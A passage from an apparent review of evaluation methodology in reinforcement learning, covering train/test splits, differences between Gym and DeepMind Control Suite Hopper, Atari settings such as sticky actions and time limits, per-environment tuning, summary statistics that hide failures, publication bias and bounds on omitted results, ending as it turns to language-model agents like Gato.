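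More varied training would probably help, as it did in CoinRun, but only with things that the generator varies. The coin is at the far right of every CoinRun level, so even unlimited levels give an agent no reason to look for the coin instead of running right. Ordinary test levels can't distinguish the two behaviors, so a researcher would have to move the coin to find out which one the agent had learned.

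### Matching the split to the claim

The claim determines what researchers need to keep out of training:

| Claim | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays this version of the game well | The game itself | The same game |
| The agent can play new levels | A random set of levels | New levels from the same generator |
| The agent copes with a certain kind of change | The ordinary game | Variations with that change |
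| The method works across games | A new agent for each game, with settings chosen on other games | Games not used to choose the settings |
| One trained agent can play new games | Many games | Other games, with no further training |

To claim that a method works across games and that its agents handle new levels, a researcher needs to hold out both games and levels. With Procgen, the researcher could tune the hyperparameters on eight randomly chosen games, fix them, and then train a new agent on 500 levels of each remaining game and test it on new levels. Five runs per game would take about 960 hours on a graphics processor in hard mode, or 120 in easy mode with 200 training levels. The paper should give the training and test scores for every game, along with the mode and the number of training levels. If computing time allows, repeating the experiment with a different number of training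 levels would show whether the ranking of methods depends on that number.

For altered games, researchers should choose the variations before they see any agent's score, ideally at random within each kind of change. They should also train some agents directly on each variation. If these agents do well where the original agents fail, the variation is learnable and the original agents' failure comes from a lack of transfer. If the newly trained agents also fail, the variation may be too hard. Any comparison with people should use the same variations, including those on which the agents did well.

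## Versions, settings and tuning: when the same environment gives different answers

Two groups can both report results on Hopper or Breakout while using different physics, rewards or rules for ending an episode. They can also tune an agent separately for each environment, so that one algorithm's name covers many configurations. Readers can't tell from a list of environments how each one was set up or how the agent was tuned.

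### One robot in two simulators

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Researchers commonly use two versions, one from OpenAI Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), and both run on the MuJoCo physics engine. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested whether algorithms that do well on one version also do well on the other.

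They chose four algorithms whose original papers had all used the Gym version. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) learns from its own experience and served as the baseline. MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment and train partly on experience that the model generates, much as SimPLe did on Atari. DIAYN ignores the task's reward and tries to learn a set of distinct skills. Each algorithm kept the same hyperparameters throughout. For the three that use rewards, the comparison covered 30 runs and included a third version, Gym without its rule that a fall ends the episode:

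| Algorithm | Gym | Gym, falls don't end the episode | DMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | About the same | Struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | About the same | No reward |

MBPO and ALM rank at least level with SAC on Gym but last on DMC, so a reader who saw only one set of results would get a very different impression of them from a reader who saw only the other. With 30 runs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Moderate tuning didn't help MBPO or ALM on DMC. Model-based methods can do well on the DMC task, though, as a later one called TD-MPC2 does.

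DIAYN learned different kinds of skills on Gym and DMC. In its original paper, the Gym Hopper learned a variety of dynamic movements, but on DMC the robot moved straight into a fixed pose and stayed there. DIAYN rewards an agent when a second network can identify which skill it is performing, and still poses are easy to tell apart. On Gym, the episode ends early if the robot topples, which probably pushes the agent towards skills that involve balance and movement. The evidence for this comparison is weaker because it consists of pictures of eight of the 20 skills from one run.

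### Why ending the episode early is only part of the answer

The DMC Hopper has one more link in its torso than the Gym Hopper, and so one more joint to control. Gym rewards the robot for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a small penalty for using large forces, while DMC keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Gym ends the episode when the robot topples, while DMC continues to 1,000 steps. A DMC robot that falls early can therefore spend most of the episode on the ground earning nothing, which makes rewards rarer in practice.

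Early termination cannot be the only explanation. Removing the rule from Gym hurt MBPO but made little difference to ALM, which earned nothing on DMC. Something else must have stopped ALM there, such as the body, the reward or a less visible difference in the physics.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, list several of these less visible differences. For example, Gym's Hopper has more joint damping, and Gym simulates movement in shorter time steps with a more accurate method. They also found that MBPO did fairly well with a two-legged walker on both suites, even though DMC never ends an episode early. Neither study changed the body, reward and physics one at a time, so these results don't show how much each one matters.

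The problem goes well beyond Hopper. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO on six Gym tasks and 15 DMC tasks with the same hyperparameters. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks, but on six of the DMC tasks it never improved on a random policy. They tried 174 variations of the hyperparameters on two of the failing tasks, and none worked consistently. They also replaced MBPO's learned model with the simulator, so that its predictions were perfect. MBPO could then learn where it had failed before, but on four of the six tasks in that test it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.

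### A design flaw that Gym did not expose

A follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced much of MBPO's failure to two details of its design. MBPO trains one set of networks to predict both the robot's next state and the reward. If the numbers describing the state are much larger than the reward, errors in predicting the state dominate training and the networks hardly learn the reward. On a DMC task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the networks predicted rewards close to zero even when the real rewards were much higher. Since 95% of MBPO's training data came from these predictions, the agent learned to expect almost no reward whatever it did.

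MBPO also predicts the change in the robot's state instead of the next state itself. This common choice works well when movement is smooth, but it made the predictions much less certain on the humanoid task. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put the state and reward on comparable scales and switched to predicting the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they allowed MBPO to beat SAC on five of the seven DMC tasks tested while keeping its strong results on all six Gym tasks.

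Gym had therefore made MBPO look more general than it was, but the DMC results understated the promise of the underlying idea. The repair worked on five of the seven DMC tasks, but these were selected because MBPO had failed on them, so that success rate doesn't estimate how often the repaired version would beat SAC across DMC. The two tasks it didn't fix were both Hopper tasks. Removing a contact sensor from the robot's observations brought the repaired MBPO level with SAC at standing but not at hopping, so the original Hopper result remains partly unexplained.

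### Atari settings that change the test

Everyone who uses Breakout in the ALE gets the same game, but researchers still choose the settings under which the agent plays it. The best-known example is probably sticky actions, a setting that gives each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. Without it, the same sequence of actions produces the same result every time in almost every game, so an agent can score well without looking at the screen.

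Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. They compared it with DQN after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
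| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute won on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions but lost on every game with them, while DQN's scores barely changed. Sticky actions delay a new action by only a third of a frame on average, because it has a 75% chance of taking effect on each frame. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to this delay, but a memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game.

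Researchers also decide whether a training episode ends when the agent loses a life or only when the game is over. An agent learns by estimating how much reward is still to come. If the episode ends when a life is lost, that amount drops to zero, and the agent quickly learns to avoid dying. If play continues, the agent can still earn rewards in its next life, so dying lowers the estimate much less. The original DQN trained on episodes that ended with each lost life, although its test episodes lasted for the whole game. Machado and colleagues recommend ending training episodes only when the game is over, partly because a signal for lost lives is game-specific information. They also cite earlier work in which ending episodes at a lost life lowered an agent's performance, so doing this does not always make an agent look better.

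The third setting is the time limit. Many papers stop an episode after 108,000 frames (30 minutes of play), while others stop it after 18,000 (five minutes). In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. A limit of 400,000 frames (about 111 minutes) would give such an agent around 3.7 times its 30-minute score without it playing any better. A short limit can also hide differences between agents. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* notes that several strong agents have almost identical published scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survive until time runs out.

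That paper measured Rainbow and an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under different time limits, on a scale where 100% is the human world record. Rainbow's median rose from 2.35% with five minutes to 2.61% with 30 minutes and 2.83% with no limit, while its mean rose from 14.9% to 24.5%. Rainbow-IQN was ahead under all three limits, so here the time limit changed the scores but not the ranking.

Several settings together can matter as much as a new algorithm. Rainbow's published scores gave a median of 4.20% on the world-record scale. Retraining it with sticky actions, no signal for lost lives and all 18 joystick actions gave a median of 2.61%. This drop of about 1.6 percentage points is close to the 1.8 points that separated DQN from Rainbow when both used the same settings. Part of the drop may have other causes, since the new scores come from a different implementation, mostly with one run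 per game, and the old ones came from the best version of the agent saved during training.

### Tuning as hidden selection

Tuning an agent separately for each environment can inflate an average even if the paper reports every environment in the suite. Suppose an algorithm has two possible settings and faces two games:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 90 | 20 | 55 |
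| Setting B | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Best setting for each game | 90 | 80 | 85 |

A paper that tunes for each game reports 85, although no single configuration averages more than 55. In general, the average of the best scores can never be lower than the best average:

average over environments of (best score with any setting) ≥ best (average over environments with one setting)

The researcher has selected among configurations instead of environments, and readers see only the winners.

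If researchers test each setting with only a few runs, the one with the best average is often partly lucky, and its average tends to drop when someone runs it again. An algorithm with more hyperparameters gives the researcher more chances to find a lucky setting.

Sometimes the adjustment is small and has a good reason. According to *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* (2017), the 2013 DQN agent chose an action every fourth frame in all its games except Space Invaders, where it chose one every third frame. The lasers in that game blink at a rate that can hide them from an agent that sees only every fourth frame. The 2015 version combined the last two frames into one image, so it could use the same setting for every game.

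Tuning for each environment is also reasonable if people will use the method that way. An engineer with one robot doesn't need settings that work on 50 others. But the result then describes the algorithm together with a tuning procedure, and doesn't show that one configuration works across the target population. A fair comparison also has to give every algorithm the same tuning budget.

### Choosing one configuration for all environments

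Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to test for this directly. Their paper, from the 2024 Reinforcement Learning Conference, sets out four steps:

1. Run every setting of the algorithm a few times in every environment.
2. Convert each score to the share of all recorded scores in that environment that it beats, so that environments with large scores don't dominate.
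3. Choose the one setting with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that setting many more times in every environment and report the new results.

The last step keeps luck in the first from inflating the final score, because the runs used to pick the setting don't count towards that score. It also takes fairly little compute, since only one setting per algorithm needs the extra runs.

They tried the method on four algorithms and six small environments, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. In an example experiment, the algorithms ranked in the same order whether each used one setting for all six environments or was tuned separately for each environment. But the ranking alone did not show that DeepQ, a variant of DQN, looked reliable when tuned separately but did worse than random play on two of the six environments when it had to use one setting.

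Patterson and colleagues ran every algorithm 250 times with every setting in every environment to find out how often each approach gives the wrong ranking. They treated the ranking from all these runs as correct, then drew small samples of the runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With three runs per setting for tuning, their method found the correct overall ranking every time. With separate tuning and three runs, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers for the Acrobot environment and 54% for Cliff World. Even with 30 runs, the error rate in Acrobot was 22%.

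This comparison somewhat favours the new method. Ranking four algorithms over six environments combined is easier than ranking them in each environment, and the new method's conclusions about individual environments were also less consistent. The perfect record also covers only four algorithms, so algorithms with more similar performance could be harder to separate.

Patterson and colleagues then applied the method to a real disagreement about DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions, and some researchers thought it helped if the noise at each step resembled the noise at the step before. Patterson and colleagues tested 36 settings on 28 DMC tasks, then ran the chosen settings 30 times per task. The related noise gave no meaningful advantage overall. It did better on ten of the 28 tasks, but the gain was large on only one, a running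 task, so a study of that task alone could have reported a clear improvement.

One of their results complicates the ALE's original advice to tune on a few games and test on the rest. Rankings became very unstable when the simulated papers used two randomly chosen environments for tuning and all six for testing. With three runs per setting, only about 40% of the papers had the correct order. Two out of six is a small tuning set, and the result may not carry over to Atari, but it suggests that settings tuned on a handful of games can fail badly on others.

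Tuning on all the environments shows whether any single configuration can handle the whole set, while holding some back shows whether a configuration will work on environments that its designers haven't used. A claim of generality beyond the suite needs results from held-out environments, preferably with more than a few environments for tuning and several different splits. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the choice of environments carries over into their method, and that a group with more computing power can still tune its favourite algorithm more than the others.

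### DreamerV3: one configuration in many domains

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, is a prominent example of using one configuration across many environments. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists a single set of hyperparameters for all its benchmarks. The first Dreamer agent handled only continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, and the second became known for its results on Atari. DreamerV3 covers both kinds of task.

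Several of its components deal with differences in scale. One compresses large observations, and another rescales the agent's total rewards according to their recent range. These should help a single configuration cope with environments that have very different scales, which caused problems for MBPO on DMC.

This is much better evidence of generality than a high average with separate tuning, because nobody could fit the settings to each benchmark. It still depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose. They took existing suites that differ in whether they use images or direct readings of the robot's state, continuous or discrete actions, and two or three dimensions. This variety makes it harder for a method to succeed with one narrow trick, but the benchmarks are not a random sample from a defined population, so the results don't give an error margin for other domains. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil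 note that DreamerV3 has excellent results on DMC but that its designers did not test it on Gym, so whether its performance differs between the two suites, as MBPO's does, remains unexamined.

Network size is another setting that affects comparisons. In a summary of later work, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report that DreamerV3 beat a newer agent called MR.Q on Atari only with a model 40 times as large.

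### A check that readers can run

Suppose a paper reports that agent A beats agent B on Hopper. Anyone with the code for both agents can test how much this depends on the version:

1. Run both agents on the paper's version with its settings, and confirm that A wins.
2. Switch to another standard version of the same task. Keep every hyperparameter fixed, and change the code only as much as the new version requires.
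3. Run both agents at least ten times on each version, and compare the gap between them with the variation between runs.
4. If the order changes, alter one difference at a time, such as the rule for ending an episode, to find out which one matters.
5. Give both agents the same budget for retuning on the new version, and compare them again with fresh runs.

For Atari, the reader can switch sticky actions on or off, or change the time limit. The computing time is manageable for small tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil released a faster version of MBPO that completes a run of 500,000 steps in less than three hours on one graphics processor. Testing two agents on two versions of a task, with ten runs for each combination, would take 40 runs, or under five days on that processor.

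If A still wins with the settings frozen, the claim holds for at least one more version. Raw scores don't need to match, since the two Hoppers use different reward scales. If A loses but recovers after retuning, the method can handle both versions but the original configuration can't. If it still loses after retuning, the paper's claim should cover only the version it tested. Even then, MBPO's later repair shows that a small change to the algorithm may fix the problem.

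## Failures hidden in averages or left out of the report

An agent can fail completely on several games and still have an excellent average. A reader with the full table of scores can uncover those failures by calculating a different summary. If the researchers left out a game, a run or the whole study, the reader can't uncover failures in the missing results, but can still work out how far those results could change the claim.

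### Four zeros in a table of ten games

Suppose an agent gets these human-normalised scores, in per cent, on ten games:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,220 |

The mean is the sum divided by ten, and the median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend two alternatives. One is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. A quarter of ten games is two and a half, so games 3 and 8 each count half:

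(½ × 0 + 0 + 120 + 160 + 200 + ½ × 300) / 5 = 126

The other is the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which the agent falls short of a target, here 100%. Scores above the target count as no shortfall, so the gap is 4 × 100 / 10, or 40 points. A reader can also calculate the share of games in which the agent scored at least 100%.

The next table shows all five measures for these scores. It also shows what they would be if the agent had reached 100% on the four failed games, and if its authors had left those games out:

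| Measure | All ten games | Zeros raised to 100% | Zeros left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 250% | 290% | 417% |
| Median | 140% | 140% | 250% |
| Interquartile mean | 126% | 156% | 277% |
| Optimality gap | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| Share of games passed | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The median stays the same when the agent goes from total failure to human level on four games, because it depends only on the two middle scores. The mean rises by 40 points, but it would rise just as much if the agent improved from 1,220% to 1,620% on game 10 and still failed on those four. The interquartile mean changes because it excludes only the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and the zeros make up more than a quarter. If there were only two zeros, it would exclude both.

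The zeros strongly affect both the optimality gap and the share of games passed, but only the optimality gap improves when a zero becomes a near miss. If the agent scored 95% on the four games, it would still pass only 60% of the ten, but its optimality gap would fall to 2 points. Scores of 120% and 1,220% count the same in both measures, so they are poor guides to how well an agent plays the games it has mastered.

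Leaving out the zeros improves all five measures, and none of them can reveal that anything is missing.

### Showing the whole distribution

A *performance profile* avoids reducing the scores to one number. For every possible score τ, it gives the share of runs that did better:

F(τ) = (number of runs scoring above τ) / (number of all runs)

With one run on each of the ten games, the profile stays at 60% from τ = 0 to τ = 100%, then falls to 30% at 200% and 10% at 1,000%. On a graph, the four failures appear as a gap at the left edge, where the curve starts at 60% instead of 100%. The median is roughly where the curve crosses 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve if no score is negative.

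If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, the first agent is better at every level of performance, but the curves often cross. On 55 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm called IQN seemed better than Rainbow at reaching scores above 200% but worse at reaching lower ones. They also found that recent algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level. DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3, scored above 5,000% on the game James Bond, which alone adds at least 90 percentage points to its mean over 55 games.

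### What a hundred runs per game revealed

Few groups have the computing power for many runs, so published averages also depend on luck. Most papers on Atari 100k, the 26-game test of learning from two hours of play, used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms and a variant of one of them 100 times on each game, then drew small random samples of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Including some extra runs as a check, the study took 2,400 to 3,600 days of computing on a graphics processor.

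The medians varied so much that researchers would need about 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate them reliably. They were also biased, because the median of noisy averages is not, in general, centred on the true median. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 3 percentage points. SPR's average advantage over a competing method was only 8 points. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs and was much less biased.

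Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed results on Procgen, using ten runs per game in easy mode. They calculated the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a run of the new algorithm beats a run of the old one on a randomly chosen game. A value of 50% means the two are equally likely to win. Several published improvements had values of only 50–70%, and UCB-DrAC had a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, the algorithm it was claimed to improve on.

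These percentages measure how often one method beats another across the games, not the probability that a claim is true. A method that always wins on ten of the 16 games and always loses on the other six has a probability of improvement of 62.5%, and its average score could well be higher than the other method's. But a value that low is still evidence against calling the method better across the suite, because it loses on many of the games.

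Agarwal and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in an average by resampling the recorded runs thousands of times and recalculating the average each time. This normally keeps the games fixed, but when they resampled the games as well, the range of plausible averages on Atari became much wider. The wider range is more relevant to a claim of generality because it treats the tested games as a sample from a larger population. It still assumes the sample is fair, so it can't correct for researchers choosing easy games.

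Summary statistics can also hide failed runs within a single environment. For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs failed, with scores near zero. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that excluded these runs. For example, if 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score zero, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, which gives a range of 193 to 927. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, which in this example would start at zero.

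### Agent57 and the hardest games

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, deliberately aimed at the games where earlier agents failed. They reported several measures side by side, including the *capped mean*, which counts any score above 100% as 100% and any score below zero as zero. The 5th percentile describes performance on the worst few games:

| Measure | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 with controller | NGU |
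|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% | 5,462% | 3,422% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% | 2,358% | 1,360% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| 5th percentile | 116.7% | 0.03% | 93.3% | 64.1% |
| Games above human level | 57 | 51 | 54 | 51 |

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it, has the highest mean and median of the four but the lowest capped mean. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 points to its mean over 57 games, but did no better than random play on Venture. Agent57 is therefore the better agent if breadth matters more than high scores, as it does for a claim of generality. Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) note in DeepMind's announcement of Agent57 that average scores had risen for years while agents from 2019 still struggled on the same games as agents from 2012.

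Agent57 builds on NGU, a novelty-seeking agent, and learns 32 ways of playing that differ in how much weight they give novelty and how far ahead they look. A controller tracks which of them earn the most points in the current game and uses those more often, so nobody has to tune the agent for each game by hand. In Skiing, where the whole score comes at the end, the controller soon shifted to the ones that look far ahead. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues made R2D2, another earlier agent, look that far ahead in every game, it passed the human score in Skiing but became unstable elsewhere.

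The result also depends on a very large amount of training. Within 5 billion frames, Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games, the same number as MuZero's total. The other six took longer, and Skiing took 78 billion frames. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored about 3,100 points in Alien after 1 billion frames and 252,900 after 90 billion. Its successor, MEME, scored 83,700 after 1 billion. A count of games passed is hard to interpret without knowing how much training the agent had.

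Two details make the 57 out of 57 somewhat less impressive. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six runs and used the highest score this average reached during training, so an agent could pass a game without staying above the human score. They also compared versions of the agent on ten games they considered challenging, including most of the hard-exploration games. Because they designed the agent partly around the hardest games, success on those games is weaker evidence about games outside the suite.

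### How good is the human?

Whether an agent is "superhuman" depends on which human it is compared with. Rainbow's published scores have a median of about 200% on the usual scale, where a games tester's score counts as 100%, but only 4.2% when the human world record counts as 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* also tested an improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, without a time limit. Rainbow-IQN beat the world record on four of 58 games, and its median on the world-record scale was 3.1%.

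Some failures show up under the higher standard but not the usual one. In Bowling, for example, the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. Its training counted every reward as at most one point, so knocking down pins one at a time gave it more reward than a single large bonus.

Passing the usual human score can also mean near-perfect play in one game and only modest skill in another. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and perfect play −3,272. The human score is 92% of the way from random to perfect, so on the usual scale, where random play is 0% and the human is 100%, no agent can score above about 108%. On Beam Rider, MuZero's score was more than 270 times the human reference.

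Agarwal and colleagues did not compare agents with human world records in their main results because players set many of those records over several hours, while agents usually get 30 minutes. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, extended the records to all 57 games and gives Agent57 a mean of 126% on the world-record scale. A few very high scores can lift a mean, so this figure does not show that Agent57 beats most of the records. Final scores also leave out how much more the agent practised than human players. Fan calculates that 100 billion frames, roughly Agent57's training budget, would take a person 52.7 years of continuous play.

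### The publication filter

A reader who has every score can see all of these problems. Dehghani and colleagues describe a more serious one, which is that researchers sometimes don't report unsuccessful experiments, often to avoid negative reviews. This is an observation about the field rather than a measurement. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) argues that authors have to show a significant improvement, which gives them a motive to choose datasets that suit their algorithm. The bias can be especially large when they report only a few datasets.

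Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, so that each game is a coin toss. A group that tests five games and reports all five has a 1 in 32 chance, about 3%, of seeing the new method win every game. If the group tests ten games and reports only the best five, it has a 62% chance of getting at least five wins, which would let it report five wins out of five using only genuine scores.

The same thing can happen without any group hiding a result. If 20 groups each test a useless method on five games, the chance that at least one of them wins all five is 47%. If only that group publishes, readers see a perfect record and never learn about the other 19 attempts.

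A report that lists only wins should make a reader a little suspicious. Patterson and colleagues tell researchers that their algorithm is unlikely to be the best in every environment and advise them to report both good and bad performance.

### Keeping the best run

Researchers can also include every game but report only the best result on each. The maximum of several noisy measurements is usually higher than their average. If ten evaluations were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the agent had not improved between them.

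Two papers in the Atari 100k literature reported maximums of this sort. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training, and the SUNRISE paper reported the best of eight hyperparameter settings separately for each game. CURL had appeared to be better than an older algorithm, DER. But when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, its results were far above those published for CURL, which was strong evidence that DER was better. Much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage over DER could also come from taking the best setting for each game.

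Agarwal and colleagues reject the argument that researchers can report the best run because a user could train an agent ten times and keep the best one. They reply that this describes a different algorithm, one that includes all ten training runs. To evaluate it fairly, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure several times and count the training used in all ten runs.

### Exclusions that readers can check

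*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* is a good model for reporting an exclusion. It gives separate reasons for dropping Double Dunk (no good expert to imitate) and Montezuma's Revenge (rare rewards). It also explains that the study stopped at eight games because computing resources and the researchers' time were limited.

A reader can therefore tell apart technical failures, decisions about scope, and a lack of resources. The main text also limits the conclusion to games with frequent rewards. The disclosure's one weakness is that the reasons appear in an appendix, while the abstract refers to results "in all games". Someone who reads only the abstract would not know about the exclusions.

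Disclosure also lets readers notice when a conclusion goes too far. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports only one run per game on the full suite because resources were limited, but repeats 14 of the games five times. The paper states that the selection favoured games on which Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN had differed most in the first run, and left out games that were too hard or too easy. Scores varied little between runs on these 14 games, and the paper assumes that the same would hold for the whole suite. This inference is weak for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a run may depend on whether the agent happens to find a rare reward.

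### How common is omission?

No published survey appears to measure how often reinforcement learning researchers test an agent in an environment and then leave out the result. *Position* (2024), which argues that benchmarking has limits as a research method, examined 144 NeurIPS 2022 papers whose main contribution was not theoretical. Of these, 131 compared methods on at least one environment, but the survey counted types of experiment, not missing results.

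Even published results are difficult to collect. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) found no comprehensive collection of benchmark results and had to exclude Atari papers that did not give a median score.

The closest measured evidence comes from another field. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) analysed a random sample of papers that use machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe things like fluid flow. The share of positive results was unusually high compared with other sciences. The review also found evidence that researchers were either not publishing negative results or presenting them as positive. This makes similar omissions in reinforcement learning more plausible, but it doesn't show how common they are in Atari papers.

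Measuring omission directly requires a record of what researchers planned or ran. *Registered reports* could provide one. Reviewers judge the question and methods before the experiments begin, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. Comparing the plans with the finished papers would show which environments were left out. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that psychologists have used registered reports to publish more null findings, and suggests that machine learning could benefit too.

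### How much could the missing games matter?

A reader who doesn't know why games are missing can still calculate the lowest and highest possible pass rates. Suppose a paper reports results for 26 of a suite's 57 games and the agent passes 13 of them. The reported pass rate is 50%. If the agent would fail all 31 missing games, its pass rate on the full suite is 13/57, or 23%. If it would pass them all, the rate is (13 + 31)/57, or 77%.

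More generally, if the agent passes k of n reported games in a population of N, then

k / N ≤ true share passed ≤ (k + N − n) / N

The two limits differ by (N − n)/N, the share of games that are missing, which is 54 percentage points here. Calculating them requires no assumption about how anyone chose the games. It does require assuming that the reported passes are correct, so luck in a small number of runs adds further uncertainty.

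EfficientZero passed 14 of the 26 games in Atari 100k. Its pass rate over the 55-game version of the suite could be from 25% to 78%, depending on how it would do on the other 29 games. An agent that passed half of all 55 games could therefore be more or less general than EfficientZero.

This method also works for the capped mean, because each missing score must lie between 0 and 100%. If the 26 reported games had a capped mean of 70%, the capped mean for all 57 would be between 32% and 86%. The method doesn't give a useful upper limit for the ordinary mean, since a single missing game could have a score of many thousands of per cent. For the median over 57 games to be above human level, the agent must score above human level on at least 29 of them, so results from 26 games cannot guarantee this even if the agent does so on every one.

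Extra information can narrow the range. Atari 100k leaves out five of the seven hard-exploration games. If the agent in the first example was tested on Atari 100k, and there is good reason to think it would fail on those five, the upper limit drops from 77% to 68%. If the missing games as a group are at least as hard for the agent as the reported ones, it would pass at most half of them, and the upper limit becomes 50%. BBF scored lower on the games outside Atari 100k, which supports this second assumption for agents of its type. The lower limit could also rise if similar agents have always passed certain missing games.

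### When to count a missing result as a failure

When authors claim success on a whole suite but report only part of it, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the agent failed on the missing games, since readers have no evidence that it succeeded. It is also reasonable to suspect failure if the authors used a game for tuning, or reported it for competing methods, but left it out of their own results. The suspicion is stronger if the missing games are mostly ones that similar agents do badly on.

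The rule for selecting games sometimes shows whether a missing game was a failure. Atari 100k's rule implies that any game that was tried with SimPLe and then dropped was one where SimPLe failed within that training budget. EfficientZero inherited the list, so the absence of the same games from its results doesn't show whether it was tried on them and failed.

Cost is often a believable reason for reporting only some games. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor, so a small group that reports ten games may have run out of money. This explanation is most convincing when the group used a list someone else had chosen, ran every method on the same games, and left out easy games as well as hard ones.

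A limited budget can explain why a paper has only ten games, but it doesn't explain the choice of those ten. If each game costs about the same to run, the researchers could have picked ten at random on the same budget.

Cost and failure are harder to separate when difficult games need more training. If Agent57's designers had stopped at 5 billion frames to save money and left out the games it had not yet passed, they could have reported success on 51 out of 51 games. The correct figure would have been 51 out of 57, or 89%, with the other six listed as not passed within 5 billion frames.

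## Language-model agents: task subsets, harnesses and demonstrations

Agent57 used a separately trained network for each of its 57 Atari games, an approach it shared with DQN. Researchers have since moved to single networks that handle many tasks, and a language model can attempt a new task from written instructions alone. Adding a task to a table of results therefore takes much less work than it did on Atari. It is also easier to try many tasks, model variants or harnesses and report only some of them.

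### One network and 604 tasks

Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) introduced Gato, an early agent of this type, in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained one network on 604 tasks, mostly by having it imitate recordings of agents that were already good at them. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Reed and colleagues graphed the number of tasks on which Gato reached each percentage of the expert's score, with random play at 0%. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks, about 75% of the total, and scored lower on up to 150 others. An average could have hidden those lower scores.

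The count of 450 tasks out of 604 depends on how many tasks each suite contributes. DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation and puzzle games, supplied 254 of them. If Gato passed all 254, it needed to pass only 196 of the other 350 (56%) to reach 450. Half of an expert's score is a modest standard, and Gato had trained on the tasks in the graph. The result shows that one network can have many skills, but it is weaker evidence about whether the network can learn new ones. In a smaller experiment with four tasks kept out of training, Gato's earlier training didn't help it learn the Atari game Boxing.

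Today's language models are far broader than Gato. The same model can write software, solve open problems in mathematics and control a simulated humanoid robot. It is less clear how much of that breadth a given table of results shows.

### Coding problems that would not run

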